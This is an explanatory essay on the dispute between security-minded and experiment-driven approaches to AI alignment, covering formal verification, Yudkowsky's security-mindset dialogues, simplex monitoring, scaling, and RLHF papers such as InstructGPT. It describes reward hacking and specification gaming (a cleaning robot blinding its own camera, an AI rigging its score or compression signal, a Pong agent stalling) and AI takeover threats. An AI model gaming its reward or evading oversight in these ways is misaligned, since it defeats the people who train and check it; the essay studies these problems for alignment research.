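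Gerwin Klein led the team that in 2009 completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, compared with a few million in Linux. Klein told MIRI that it is too late to verify a system once it is finished, because the design is then hard to change if the proof uncovers a serious fault. Planning ahead also saved his team effort later. Once they had proved that the code matched a simpler description, they could prove further properties from the description alone, and one of these later proofs took a twentieth of the original effort.

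Greg Morrisett, a computer scientist at Harvard, also thought that rebuilding a system almost always made it more secure than adding protections afterwards. He said the email program Sendmail had had more security problems than he could count, while qmail, written as a secure alternative, had had one bug that might matter. But he told MIRI that security is a secondary concern for almost all systems, and that rebuilding is usually too expensive. Windows XP, for example, had more than 50 million lines of code. He wanted tools that give some assurance for a little effort and more for greater effort.

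These interviews are good evidence that late fixes work badly in conventional software, but weaker evidence about AI. MIRI chose interviewees who had made careers of proving software correct, and Morrisett said he had not thought much about intelligent systems. Klein regarded programs that reason for themselves as closer to science fiction than reality. He added that nobody can verify the safety of a system whose behaviour is truly unexpected, because nobody knows what it will do.

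Fisher and Klein both suggested a partial workaround called a simplex architecture. For example, a complicated controller flies an aircraft while a much simpler one monitors the flight. If the aircraft is about to leave its safe limits, the simple controller takes over and lands it. Engineers then only have to verify the simple controller and the mechanism that switches to it.

Steinhardt told Muehlhauser in January 2014 that "cultural distance" might be a bigger obstacle between MIRI and other researchers than the number of steps in MIRI's argument. In MIRI's (2014) summary, he said he would start the argument with the harm that badly engineered systems cause and people's growing reliance on autonomous ones. Muehlhauser had once drafted a paper along those lines, but some people did not like the framing.

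### Ordinary paranoia and the deeper skill

In November 2017, Yudkowsky published two dialogues between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a computer-security professional. Amber doesn't see why security needs its own methods, since all programmers try to stop their programs from misbehaving.

Coral answers that a program that accepts one kilobyte of input has 2^8000 possible inputs, or about 10^2400. Even if 10^100 of them make it do something its designer never intended, those are only one in 10^2300 of the total. A computer trying a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program might.

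She then describes two levels of skill. "Ordinary paranoia" means imagining attacks and blocking each one. The deeper skill is finding the assumptions a design's safety depends on and removing as many as possible. Schneier did not make this division, and Yudkowsky says it is his own.

The main example is a computer that has to check passwords. The obvious design stores them in a file, and an ordinary paranoid hides that file in a protected part of the disk. Amber suggests encrypting it. But the computer has to decrypt the file whenever someone logs in, so the key must also be somewhere on the machine, and an attacker could steal both. Encrypting the key with a second hidden key adds little, and so would using seven keys, because one bug that lets an attacker read the whole disk would expose them all. Every extra piece of hiding code might also contain such a bug.

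A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but that nobody knows how to reverse. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. The system's security no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file. Coral would still protect the file, but only as a second line of defence.

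She also recommends writing down the full argument for a system's safety, using plain facts. "Nobody can guess the password" won't do, because it only restates what the designer hopes. Coral prefers two claims that someone could check:

- Every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which means that an attacker faces about 2^50, or a quadrillion, equally likely possibilities.
- No attacker can make more than a trillion guesses.

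The second claim depends on three smaller ones: the system accepts one guess per second on each connection, the attack lasts less than a month, and the attacker has fewer than 300,000 connections. Those limits allow at most about 800 billion guesses, which gives the attacker less than one chance in a thousand of guessing correctly.

Writing the argument out makes its weak points easier to see. An attacker who has stolen the file of hashes can test guesses on his own computers without the limit of one guess per second, so fifty bits may be too few.

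The deeper skill also changes how people treat failures that look harmless. Companies used to email customers from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Someone registered it and began to receive the replies and undelivered messages, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. Using an address they controlled would have been safer for the companies than trying to predict which messages might be dangerous, because it would have protected them even from dangers they failed to imagine. The developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, follow the same principle when they treat every bug that can crash the system as a security hole, because a crash proves that they have misunderstood some part of their own code.

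### From attackers to optimisers

An AI system that works as intended has no attacker inside it. The analogy depends on Coral's remark that "optimization" matters more than the adversary. By this she means any process that searches for particular outcomes and selects them. The argument has four steps:

1. Designers give an AI a measure of success that roughly matches what they want.
2. The AI searches a vast range of possible actions for those that score highest.
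3. In a few unusual cases the measure is badly wrong, and an action that the designers would hate scores higher than anything they had in mind.
4. Random tests would almost never reach those cases. A search for high scores is drawn to them because they score highly, and a more powerful search will find more of them.

If this is right, good average performance is weak evidence of what a powerful optimiser will do. *AI safety mindset*, an article on Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, gives an example. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI would take up science and art if its goal was to get better at compressing what it senses, because discovering a pattern lets it describe the same data more briefly. But the AI could do far better by building a device that sends it encrypted strings of zeros and later reveals the key. Each string would look random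 until the AI received the key, which would let it compress the string to almost nothing. The AI would be doing what its goal rewards, without malice or malfunction.

Arbital also uses logic to explain why security is harder than ordinary engineering. A bridge-builder has to show that there is a design *d* that works, or ∃*d* Works(*d*). A security engineer has to show that there is a design that survives every attack *a*, or ∃*d* ∀*a* Survives(*d*, *a*). One successful attack refutes the claim that a given design is secure, but no number of failed attacks can prove it. In the AI version, *a* stands for anything the system might find to do.

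This way of thinking also strengthened MIRI's preference for simple, mathematical designs. In 1926 German engineers added a reflector to the Enigma cipher machine, which scrambled each letter several more times but also meant that no letter could stand for itself. This flaw helped codebreakers enormously. MIRI used an exercise to train new researchers to expect such surprises. Each wrote a short program that would do something useful, or destroy the world, if it ran on a computer with unlimited power. Senior researchers then argued about what the program would really do.

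Yudkowsky applied the lesson about assumptions to an AI that improves itself overnight while its programmers sleep. When someone told him that such an AI was unlikely to improve fast enough to be dangerous, he replied that nobody should have to guess. He said the system should measure its own improvement and stop at a set limit until a programmer approves further improvement. It should also wait for permission before using a new ability, so that safety does not depend on how quickly a person can press a button. This is good advice for either camp because it does not require them to agree about how fast AI will improve.

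Soares said that the purpose of alignment research is to prevent hostile behaviour from arising at all. He called trying to outwit a hostile superintelligence a losing game, and MIRI did not hope to do so.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, doubted that powerful AI would search the way the argument describes. He thought a system pursuing one explicit goal would break so many common-sense rules that it would be useless long before it reached human ability. A successful system would have to learn those rules from people. It would probably be uncertain about its goals and pick up some human caution, and both would steer it away from extreme actions. He also hoped AI systems would fail first in ways that people could survive and learn from.

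Shah's objection is strong against an AI that consults a single fixed formula, but weaker when developers train a model intensively on an automatic score, because the training process itself searches for whatever scores well.

There is now good evidence that capable automated search finds flaws that ordinary use does not. In August 2026 Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, relayed a report from Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language. After a patch for a security flaw was posted publicly for discussion, attempted attacks began within about ten minutes. Maintainers normally need a few days to handle such a patch, and Madhavapeddy considered a release within a week or two reasonable. Coding agents had become so good at finding flaws that a hint was enough for them to find one. This supports the fourth step of the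 argument. However, people presumably set these agents to look for flaws, so it does not show that an AI would look for loopholes in its own instructions.

### The logistic success curve

Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017) continues the dialogue. Amber has invested in a company whose drones will buy and sell goods. Its head, Mr Topaz, plans to think about security after he has a working prototype. Amber wants Coral to advise him, and says that even raising his chance of success from 0% to 10% would be very valuable.

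Coral answers that effort usually multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against Topaz are 1,000,000 to 1, and her advice makes success five times as likely, they become 200,000 to 1. His chance is still 0.0% to one decimal place. But good work might raise another project's chance from 15% to 30% or even 80%.

Log-odds make the pattern clearer. If the probability of success is *p*, the log-odds are *x* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Turning this round gives *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve that mathematicians call logistic. Adding two units to *x* multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. The effect on the probability depends on where the project starts:

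| Chance before | Chance after adding two units | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.6 |
| 1% | 6.9% | 5.9 |
| 10% | 45% | 35 |
| 50% | 88% | 38 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 8.5 |

Suppose two researchers agree that a new alignment method multiplies the odds of success by 7.4. One starts at a 50% chance of success, which the method raises to 88%, and thinks it is a triumph. The other starts at 0.1%, which the method raises to about 0.7%, and thinks it hardly matters. The first researcher sees a gain about sixty times as large as the second does. This explains some of the frustration between the camps. When an experimentalist shows a pessimist a real improvement, the pessimist may be unimpressed, and the experimentalist may think the pessimist has not understood the result.

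The mathematics is correct, but it alone does not justify dismissing a small improvement. Improvements of this kind add up. Three of them would take a project from 0.1% to about 29%, and a fourth would take it to about 75%. The first improvement looks nearly worthless only if nobody expects the others to follow.

The starting estimate of the chance of success is also uncertain. One reader asked whether Coral could make a million predictions as confident as the one about Topaz and be wrong only once, and thought that doubting one's own model was a large part of the security mindset. A pessimist might be 90% sure that the chance of success is 0.1% but allow a 10% probability that it is 50%. The method would then be worth about 4.4 percentage points to her, nearly all from the hopeful case.

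Amber similarly proposes to assume that Coral is wrong, since otherwise Amber cannot win. Coral replies that anyone who does this repeatedly will soon be planning for an imaginary world. Coral's objection holds against simply assuming the hopeful case, but not against giving that case the weight it deserves.

Readers also gave counterexamples to Coral's claim that a project has to start with the right people. PayPal did not expect fraud to be a serious problem, but it succeeded largely because it became good at fighting fraud. A medical-equipment company made one of its own developers head of security, sent him to hackers' conferences for several years, and ended up with someone who could recognise and hire real experts. Both companies had time to learn from their mistakes, but Yudkowsky does not expect AI developers to have that time on the first critical try, when a failure could not be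 corrected afterwards.

The readers also cited Qubes, an operating system that runs programs in separate compartments, so its security depends mainly on the small piece of software that keeps them apart. This design counts against Coral's claim that every part an attacker can reach has to be robust. But its developers made security their main goal before writing any code, as she would have advised.

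### Whether training is an adversary

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5%, criticized the analogy in 2023. He argued that computer security is an unusual field whose intuitions transfer badly. If a defence stops 99% of new attacks, attackers will study it, and before long it will stop almost none. But if a technique produces an AI with good values 99% of the time, the training algorithm will not change itself to defeat the technique, so Pope considered such a technique very close to a full solution.

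He also thought that machine learning doesn't behave as security engineers would expect. People can swap neighbouring layers of a trained network with little loss of performance. They can add together the changes that different training runs made to a model and get one model that is good at several tasks. Larger models are often more robust. Cryptographic systems tolerate changes far less well. For example, systems commonly add a random "salt" to each password before hashing it, so that two people with the same password get different hashes. Adding the salt after hashing makes it almost useless.

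Pope accepted that users attack models, for example by searching for prompts that get around a chatbot's rules. But he did not think a system needed to resist every possible attack to have good values. Torture or starvation could make almost any decent person act badly, and decent people try to stay out of such situations. An AI could likewise want to avoid inputs that would corrupt it.

One reader replied that AI's intelligence is the whole reason for the comparison, because training searches for a program that scores well and may find one that can think about its overseers. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary and would call for the security mindset, and the reader agreed that training itself is not an adversary. They disagreed about how often training produces one. The reader thought that most combinations of training data and scoring rule would fail to produce an aligned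 AI, so people need the security mindset when they choose them. Pope thought that models trained on huge amounts of text already tend to interpret instructions sensibly, and that researchers had made enormous progress on the problem.

This narrows the dispute, and experiments can help with what remains. Pope is right that security engineers' experience cannot settle how often training goes wrong. But his examples of robustness mostly involve changes that nobody designed to cause harm. Academic machine learning has its own security tradition, and its researchers have broken most of the published defences against adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool a model. A network can therefore withstand many untargeted changes and still fail when someone deliberately searches for its weaknesses.

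The meaning of Pope's 99% figure also depends on whether it counts training runs or situations. If 99 training runs in 100 produce a system with thoroughly good values, the technique is excellent, though the one failure still matters if the system it produces is powerful enough. If a single system behaves well in 99 situations out of 100, it may encounter the situations where it behaves badly every day, and a search for high scores may lead it to them.

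### The demand for a working exploit

Some critics said Yudkowsky had misunderstood security culture. Hackers have a rule, "POC or GTFO", which is short for "proof of concept or get the fuck out". Nobody gets credit for arguing that a flaw exists, however convincingly, until somebody makes the attack work, at least on a toy program.

A pseudonymous writer with experience in the security industry recommended the rule to alignment researchers in 2023. People remember warnings that came true and forget those that did not, so someone who predicts disasters can easily build a reputation. Newcomers to security are also shocked by how often their attacks almost work. One famous attack, Rowhammer, corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly reading nearby cells, but the writer argued that it mostly fails in practice because of small details that competent engineers had thought about.

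The writer imagines a partygoer warning the programmer of fingerd, a program that the Morris worm exploited in 1988. Neither understands the flaw properly. They argue in the abstract and agree on a defence against an attack that would not have worked, and they leave the actual flaw unfixed. A working demonstration would have shown them what to fix.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) similarly complained that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relied on vague theory and long parables instead of evidence. They were defending their own work against the charge that it would destroy the world.

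The best reply distinguishes a specific warning from general doubt. If Alice says Bob's program has a particular flaw, Bob can reasonably ask her to demonstrate it. But if Bob says he is 99.99999% sure his program has no serious flaws, Alice can doubt him without finding one, because so many programmers have said the same and been wrong. Security professionals act without a demonstration when the track record is bad enough. Mozilla's developers, for example, treated crashes in the Firefox browser as security problems and fixed them because they presumed someone could exploit at least a few.

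Critics answered that Mozilla could presume crashes were exploitable because hackers had turned thousands of similar ones into attacks, whereas alignment researchers have no such record. This is a good answer for known kinds of bug, but cryptographers have prepared for attacks that had never been carried out. By 2006 they were holding conferences on encryption that could resist quantum computers, when the best demonstration of the threat was a machine that had factored the number 15. However, they had a precise theory of what a larger machine could do, and the security-rigour camp has no theory as exact.

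The rule has another limit in this field, because nobody should want a working demonstration of an AI takeover. Researchers can build smaller demonstrations. Shah thought that existing demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a different goal from the intended one, were weak proofs of concept, because in most of them the researchers had set out to produce the failure, more varied training data would have fixed it, and the system's good behaviour was not part of a plan. He wanted demonstrations closer to the feared case. Both camps could accept this version of the rule, since it requires pessimists to provide evidence but not to wait for the disaster.

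AI has made the rule more important in ordinary security. *Vulnerability Finding and PoCs*, from Johannes Kepler University in Linz, recommends that AI agents that report bugs also write code to prove the bugs are real, because otherwise they will overwhelm human reviewers with false alarms.

### What carries over to AI

The claim that search finds rare flaws holds up best against these objections. It applies to users who attack a model and to training that rewards a flawed score, and it would apply most strongly to a capable system that already had bad goals. The advice to make safety depend on as few assumptions as possible also holds up.

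Security professionals expect a new design to fail because they have watched many designs fail, usually against attackers who certainly existed. Nobody has a comparable record of attempts to align an AI that could take over, so the security analogy can illustrate what a failure might look like but cannot establish that the chance of success is 0.1% rather than 50%.

People with long experience in security can accept the analogy between security and alignment and still see its limits. *Security Mindset*, written by someone who has attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000, argues that alignment, like security, will not happen by accident. But in a discussion of *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, the same writer called alignment a different kind of problem in many ways and could imagine people solving it before they solved software security.

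The hardest lesson to transfer to AI is to design a system with proof in mind from the start. Fisher's programmers at least knew what their code relied on, even if they had not written it down. Nobody writes the detailed workings of a neural network, so no programmer can explain what they rely on. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) suggested combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, made this approach one of its original areas of interest and moved it into a broader area in August 2026.

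Such proofs have to cover more than the software. One contributor to a discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* pointed out that proving a program secure against attack is much easier than proving that it isn't a threat to anything else. The second proof would need a description of every way the program's actions could harm the rest of the world, including through sequences of steps that each seem harmless.

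The simplex architecture avoids part of this difficulty because nobody has to understand the complicated controller. It works for an aircraft because engineers can state the safe limits of speed, height and position, and because landing is nearly always a safe response. Nobody yet knows how to state the limits so precisely for an AI that writes software and advises governments.

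## Machine-learning practice and the case for learning by experiment

Machine-learning researchers routinely build programs for tasks that nobody can specify. Nobody has written down exact rules for telling whether a photograph shows a cat, but programs have recognised cats for years. Researchers collect labelled photographs, train a neural network on most of them and count its mistakes on the rest. They keep changes to the network that reduce the number of mistakes.

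People trained this way settle arguments with benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks with an agreed method of scoring. Beth, in Yudkowsky's rocket dialogue, studied cannonballs because the mathematics would show which of two researchers was wrong. A benchmark can show this even when neither researcher has a theory. Researchers also run many quick experiments. When a system with several parts works, they often remove the parts one at a time and measure how much worse it gets. This procedure, called an ablation, shows which parts matter but not why. Many researchers are content to use a part for years before anyone can explain it.

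### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, told the audience at NIPS, a leading conference, that machine learning had become alchemy. He was accepting an award that he and Ben Recht had won for an older paper that had lasted well, and he complained that the field relied on tricks nobody understood. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reported that other researchers were openly wondering the same thing.

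One of the tricks was batch normalisation, which rescales the signals passing between a network's layers during training. It works extremely well. Its inventors suggested that it helps by keeping the distribution of those signals steady, but they never specified how to measure the steadiness, and later research cast doubt on the explanation. Steinhardt and a co-author pointed out in the magazine ACM Queue that other researchers had since repeated the explanation as a well-known fact. Steinhardt admitted that he had presented speculation as explanation in one of his own papers.

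In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, called the charge of alchemy insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that engineering has almost always come before theory: people made telescopes before they understood optics, steam engines before thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. He thought this order was natural because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up complicated ones only once they have become important in practice.

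LeCun also complained that the field had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training one would end in a good solution, although it usually did. Researchers had switched to methods that came with proofs. The alternatives he considered inferior included "random feature" methods, the subject of the paper for which Rahimi and Recht had just won their award.

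The lost decade is a more relevant example for alignment than the steam engine. Klein had advised MIRI that people who want to prove a system safe must design it for proof from the start. LeCun's generation remembered when researchers in their own field preferred methods they could prove things about, and thought that preference had been a disaster. They therefore had reason to distrust a demand for proofs even before hearing about superintelligence.

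Rahimi and Recht replied that they had not asked for more theory. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said the problem was teaching. He thought LeCun had probably become good at building networks by running more experiments than almost anyone else, but said the results looked like magic to a newcomer. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht complained that experiment had come to mean "beating benchmarks" or trying things until they worked. They wanted controlled experiments that isolate a cause, as in physics.

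Their best example concerned the standard algorithm for training networks. Researchers adjust a network's design until that algorithm works well on it. An algorithm that reduces errors on the training data faster may then do worse on new data. The design and the original algorithm have come to depend on each other in ways nobody planned, and this dependence isn't visible in the benchmark score.

Another of Rahimi and Recht's examples was a network that stopped training properly after a small change in how a program rounded numbers. A colleague discovered that the change had rounded a setting of 0.999 up to 1, which made the program divide by zero. Within days, Rahimi and Recht told their readers that this was an ordinary software bug. The empirical-iteration camp admires this habit of quick public correction, which worked here because the failure was visible and easy to reproduce.

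LeCun had compared his opponents to someone who looks for lost keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who teaches cryptography, partly agreed in a 2018 post on the blog Windows on Theory, *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*. He did not want theory to hold back useful methods, but he thought that people who want to understand a landscape should start with the part they can see. He also said that cryptography had itself once been much like alchemy. One reader argued that practitioners were the ones looking under the light, improving scores with methods that tiny changes to an image could defeat.

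Each alignment camp accuses the other of working on problems because they are tractable, even if the solution to alignment lies elsewhere. MIRI chose problems that mathematicians could start on immediately. In slides for a 2023 talk, Aaronson advised researchers to start wherever they could make progress, and his list included RLHF, looking inside networks and tests for dangerous abilities. Both favored tractable problems for much the same reason, but they disagreed about how far those problems might be from the ones that must be solved to align AI.

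LeCun's history has also drawn criticism. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, quoted in VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy*, objected that such engineers built on existing natural science, whereas deep learning grew out of a loose comparison with the brain. A more serious difficulty for alignment is that when an early engine or aeroplane failed, its inventors, or at least other people, could survive and build a better one. The history is good evidence that practice can come before theory, but it is no evidence about a machine whose first serious failure might leave nobody able to build another.

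### The lesson of scaling

Larger models soon strengthened LeCun's side of the argument. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), some of the people involved recall that in the mid-2010s they noticed bigger systems were consistently more capable, and guessed that the total computation used in training might matter more than anything else. For the largest models, that total was growing tenfold a year.

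In 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve as it gets larger and trains on more data. The team then led the training of GPT-3, which has about 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. People had suggested several "walls" that might stop progress, including logical reasoning and handling images as well as text. By 2023 Anthropic thought models had overcome both.

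Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) recalls a 2019 talk in which Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, argued that human-level AI might be about six years away. Ngo thinks hardly anyone there except Legg was sympathetic to the argument. Ngo now accepts that developers have come much closer to human-level AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence.

Researchers who lived through these years had seen sceptics lose the argument, both those who said that progress needed a theory of intelligence and those who kept predicting that it would soon hit a wall. They might understandably give little weight to someone who says that alignment needs a theory and that current methods will hit a wall.

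But scaling improved a quantity researchers could measure, such as how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Researchers have no agreed measure of whether a model would behave well if it could take over. Anthropic also warned that large models differ in kind from small ones and can change suddenly and unpredictably as they grow. A smooth curve for average performance can therefore hide abrupt changes in what a model can do, and some of those changes may matter for safety.

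### Restating the worry

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to describe the dangers of AI in terms that machine-learning researchers could work with. Amodei and his co-author Steinhardt had argued with Yudkowsky three years earlier, and Christiano, another co-author, had worked on MIRI's probability result. The paper is about "accidents", meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. The group thought that talk of superintelligence was unnecessary for this purpose and often led to imprecise speculation.

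They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking.** Its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** It has to distinguish a stray sweet wrapper from a stray phone, but it cannot ask people about every object.
- **Safe exploration.** It experiments with different ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
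- **Distributional shift.** It learns to clean offices and then goes to work in a factory, where the same habits are dangerous.

Reward hacking is the same problem Soares described with his Jupiter-sized computer, which would break into the device that issues its score. Posing the problem for machine-learning systems let researchers build a small version and see what happened.

The discussion of side effects shows how these researchers worked. Nobody can list in advance everything a robot should avoid breaking, such as a vase, so they considered a general penalty for changing the world. The simplest version measures how far the room is from its original state, but a robot with that penalty would also try to stop everyone else from changing the room. A better version compares what happens with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. That version fails if the robot is carrying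 a heavy box, because suddenly doing nothing means dropping it.

They then tried penalising the robot's influence, using a measure from information theory of how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. A button that cuts off electricity to a million homes has only two settings, so it counts as one bit of influence. If someone writes down everything the robot does, that counts as enormous influence. The robot might even break the vase on purpose so that it could not break it later.

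This way of proposing a rule and then looking for a case that breaks it resembles MIRI's exercise with short programs that might destroy the world, but the two groups drew different conclusions. Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments for each problem and thought even an imperfect measure might be a useful start, whereas MIRI's researchers took the failure of such rules as a sign that the basic concepts were missing.

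### Prosaic alignment

Christiano made the main philosophical case for the experimental approach in November 2016. He asked what would happen if developers built human-level AI with existing methods, such as reinforcement learning, without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic" AI, thought there was more than a 10% chance of it, and argued that it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

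He imagined an automated company trained by reinforcement learning to maximise profit. It might sell cheaper goods than its human competitors, but it might also manipulate people and influence governments. Nobody had a method ready for making such a system do what its shareholders really wanted, and he was pessimistic about humanity's prospects if systems like it came to dominate the economy.

Ngo notes that Christiano was arguing against two groups, one of which believed that useful work had to wait until people knew more about what powerful AI would look like. Christiano answered that most alignment proposals did not depend on the missing details. Even if they did, guessing would reduce the value of the work by only a limited amount. Suppose the most likely design has a 40% chance of being the one that gets built, and every design needs a completely different solution. An hour of work on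 that design then has a 40% chance of being relevant, so an hour of work after the design is known is worth at most 1/0.4, or 2.5, times as much. That advantage is modest if waiting leaves very little time to do the work.

The other group, which included people at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably impossible. Christiano replied that this is extremely hard to know. Arbital had used logical symbols to explain that a claim of security is so demanding because a design has to survive every possible attack. The claim that no design can work is similarly demanding. In the same symbols it is ∀*d* ∃*a* ¬Survives(*d*, *a*), meaning that for every design *d*, something exists that defeats it. Anyone who asserts this has to rule out designs that nobody has thought of yet. Christiano added that if the problem was impossible, people badly needed to find out, because strong evidence might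 persuade AI developers to stop or to cooperate.

That is a good answer to someone who is certain of failure. It is weaker against a pessimist who expects failure, since she only has to believe that a solution is unlikely to be found in time. But Christiano did show that she still has a reason to want the research done.

Prosaic alignment became prominent enough that *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, written for LessWrong, divided the field into "Prosers" and "Poets". Ngo thinks Christiano was wrong to contrast prosaic alignment with trying to understand intelligence. Developers might build a neural network without understanding intelligence and then use a theory of intelligence to align it. Resolution's founders now hope to do roughly this.

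### Learning from comparisons

The first major experiment in this style tried to teach goals that nobody could write as a formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to get more. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, hid the reward from the program and used human judgement instead. Three processes ran at the same time:

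1. The program acted in a video game or a simulated robot's body, and a standard algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward.
2. A person watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip.
3. A second network, the reward predictor, learned from these choices which behaviour people preferred.

The predictor gives each clip a total reward, *R*. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then

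P = e^(*R*₁) / (e^(*R*₁) + e^(*R*₂)).

P is 50% if the totals are equal and about 88% if clip 1 is ahead by two units. Chess ratings turn a difference in strength into a chance of winning in much the same way. Training adjusts the predictor until its probabilities fit the choices people made.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked almost as well as training on the real reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the program learned most of them to some extent, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, it did better with human feedback than with the real score, because people gave it credit for any progress towards overtaking another car. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without having to define a backflip,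 using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

Christiano and colleagues then ran ablations, replacing the human judges with automatic comparisons calculated from the real reward. In one, the predictor received comparisons gathered only at the start of training. A program playing Pong, a simple table-tennis game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. The predictor had learned only part of what the game rewarded, and the program maximised that part. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the program learns.

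Both camps could cite this result. In maximising its predicted reward, the system exploited the gap between the predictor and the real goal, as the security-minded camp would expect. The researchers also noticed the problem immediately and had a remedy. But the remedy depends on people recognising bad behaviour, which is easy in Pong and much harder if the system is writing a large program or has a reason to look well behaved.

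### A laboratory for alignment

Four years later, language models could attempt almost any task that people could put into words. Most earlier alignment work had dealt with specialised systems, tested a technique on part of the problem, or been speculative. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic argued that anyone who can work on a problem directly should do so unless they have a good reason not to, and that alignment researchers no longer had one now that such models existed.

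"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (2021) describes an attempt to build an assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless". Because a general assistant can fail in many ways, it shows researchers more of what is going wrong than a narrow test does. It also lets them compare simple methods with more demanding ones. The researchers shared the worry that aligning extremely capable systems might be a different kind of problem, but they thought the best preparation was to succeed with current systems first and then study what changed as the systems grew. If they kept failing, they would learn which parts of the problem were hardest and have a persuasive argument for slowing down.

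For their first experiment, two of them wrote 14 imaginary conversations between a person and a good assistant, about 4,600 words, and put these before whatever the user typed. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the model often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. Larger models benefited more. The extra text made small models worse at other tasks, while large ones lost almost nothing. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax, and it matters because developers may reject a method that makes their models much worse at other tasks.

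The researchers next asked whether a model learns more from comparing answers than from copying good ones. Comparison worked better when answers ranged from poor to excellent, as with summaries of a text. It had little advantage when an answer could only be right or wrong, as with code that must pass a test.

They also found that it helped to give models practice at judging quality on public data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before training them on a small number of human preferences. To the surprise of some of the team, practice on simple good-or-bad labels worked better than practice on rankings. They guessed that a model that has learned one detailed ranking has to unlearn it before learning another. They built an artificial dataset to test this, the kind of experiment Rahimi and Recht had asked for, and the results supported the guess.

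Askell and colleagues did not claim to have aligned a model. They warned that a prompt might teach a model to imitate an honest person without making it honest about itself. For example, a model imitating a human assistant might imply that it could book a flight when it could not.

### From simple tasks to a product

By 2022 OpenAI had applied RLHF to a language model that customers were using. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues began with GPT-3, which was trained to continue text from the internet, so if someone asked it to write a story, it might respond with a list of other requests for stories.

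OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three steps. The contractors first wrote good answers to a range of requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. They then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

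The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. On tasks that called for answers based only on text the user supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It could also follow some instructions in languages other than English and answer questions about computer code, although its extra training had included very little of either. The reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

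Other results were weaker. InstructGPT showed no improvement on tests of social bias. It produced less offensive text than GPT-3 when users asked it to be respectful, but more when they asked for offensive text, because it followed instructions better. When asked why people should eat socks after meditating, it accepted the false premise and offered several theories. It also hedged on simple questions, perhaps because the contractors' instructions had encouraged them to reward modest answers.

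The researchers treated the model's hedging and credulity as fixable, and expected that training on examples chosen to expose these faults would greatly reduce both. They had already changed the training to fix most of another problem, in which RLHF had made the model worse at some reading and translation tests. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data reversed most of that decline.

The argument InstructGPT's developers made for their method is still the core of the empirical case, though the model is very old by the standards of current AI. They contrasted their work with earlier research that was "rather abstract", citing Soares's work at MIRI as an example. They admitted that working on existing models did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman ones, but it gave them a feedback loop that showed what worked, which they considered essential.

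The evidence partly supports this. In five years, RLHF went from teaching backflips to training models to follow ordinary requests in English, and few people would have predicted how well it transferred. (Whether it also sped up dangerous AI development is a separate dispute.) But contractors judged which answers they liked on typical requests, which tests average behaviour and provides little evidence about rare cases in which a capable system might gain from misbehaving.

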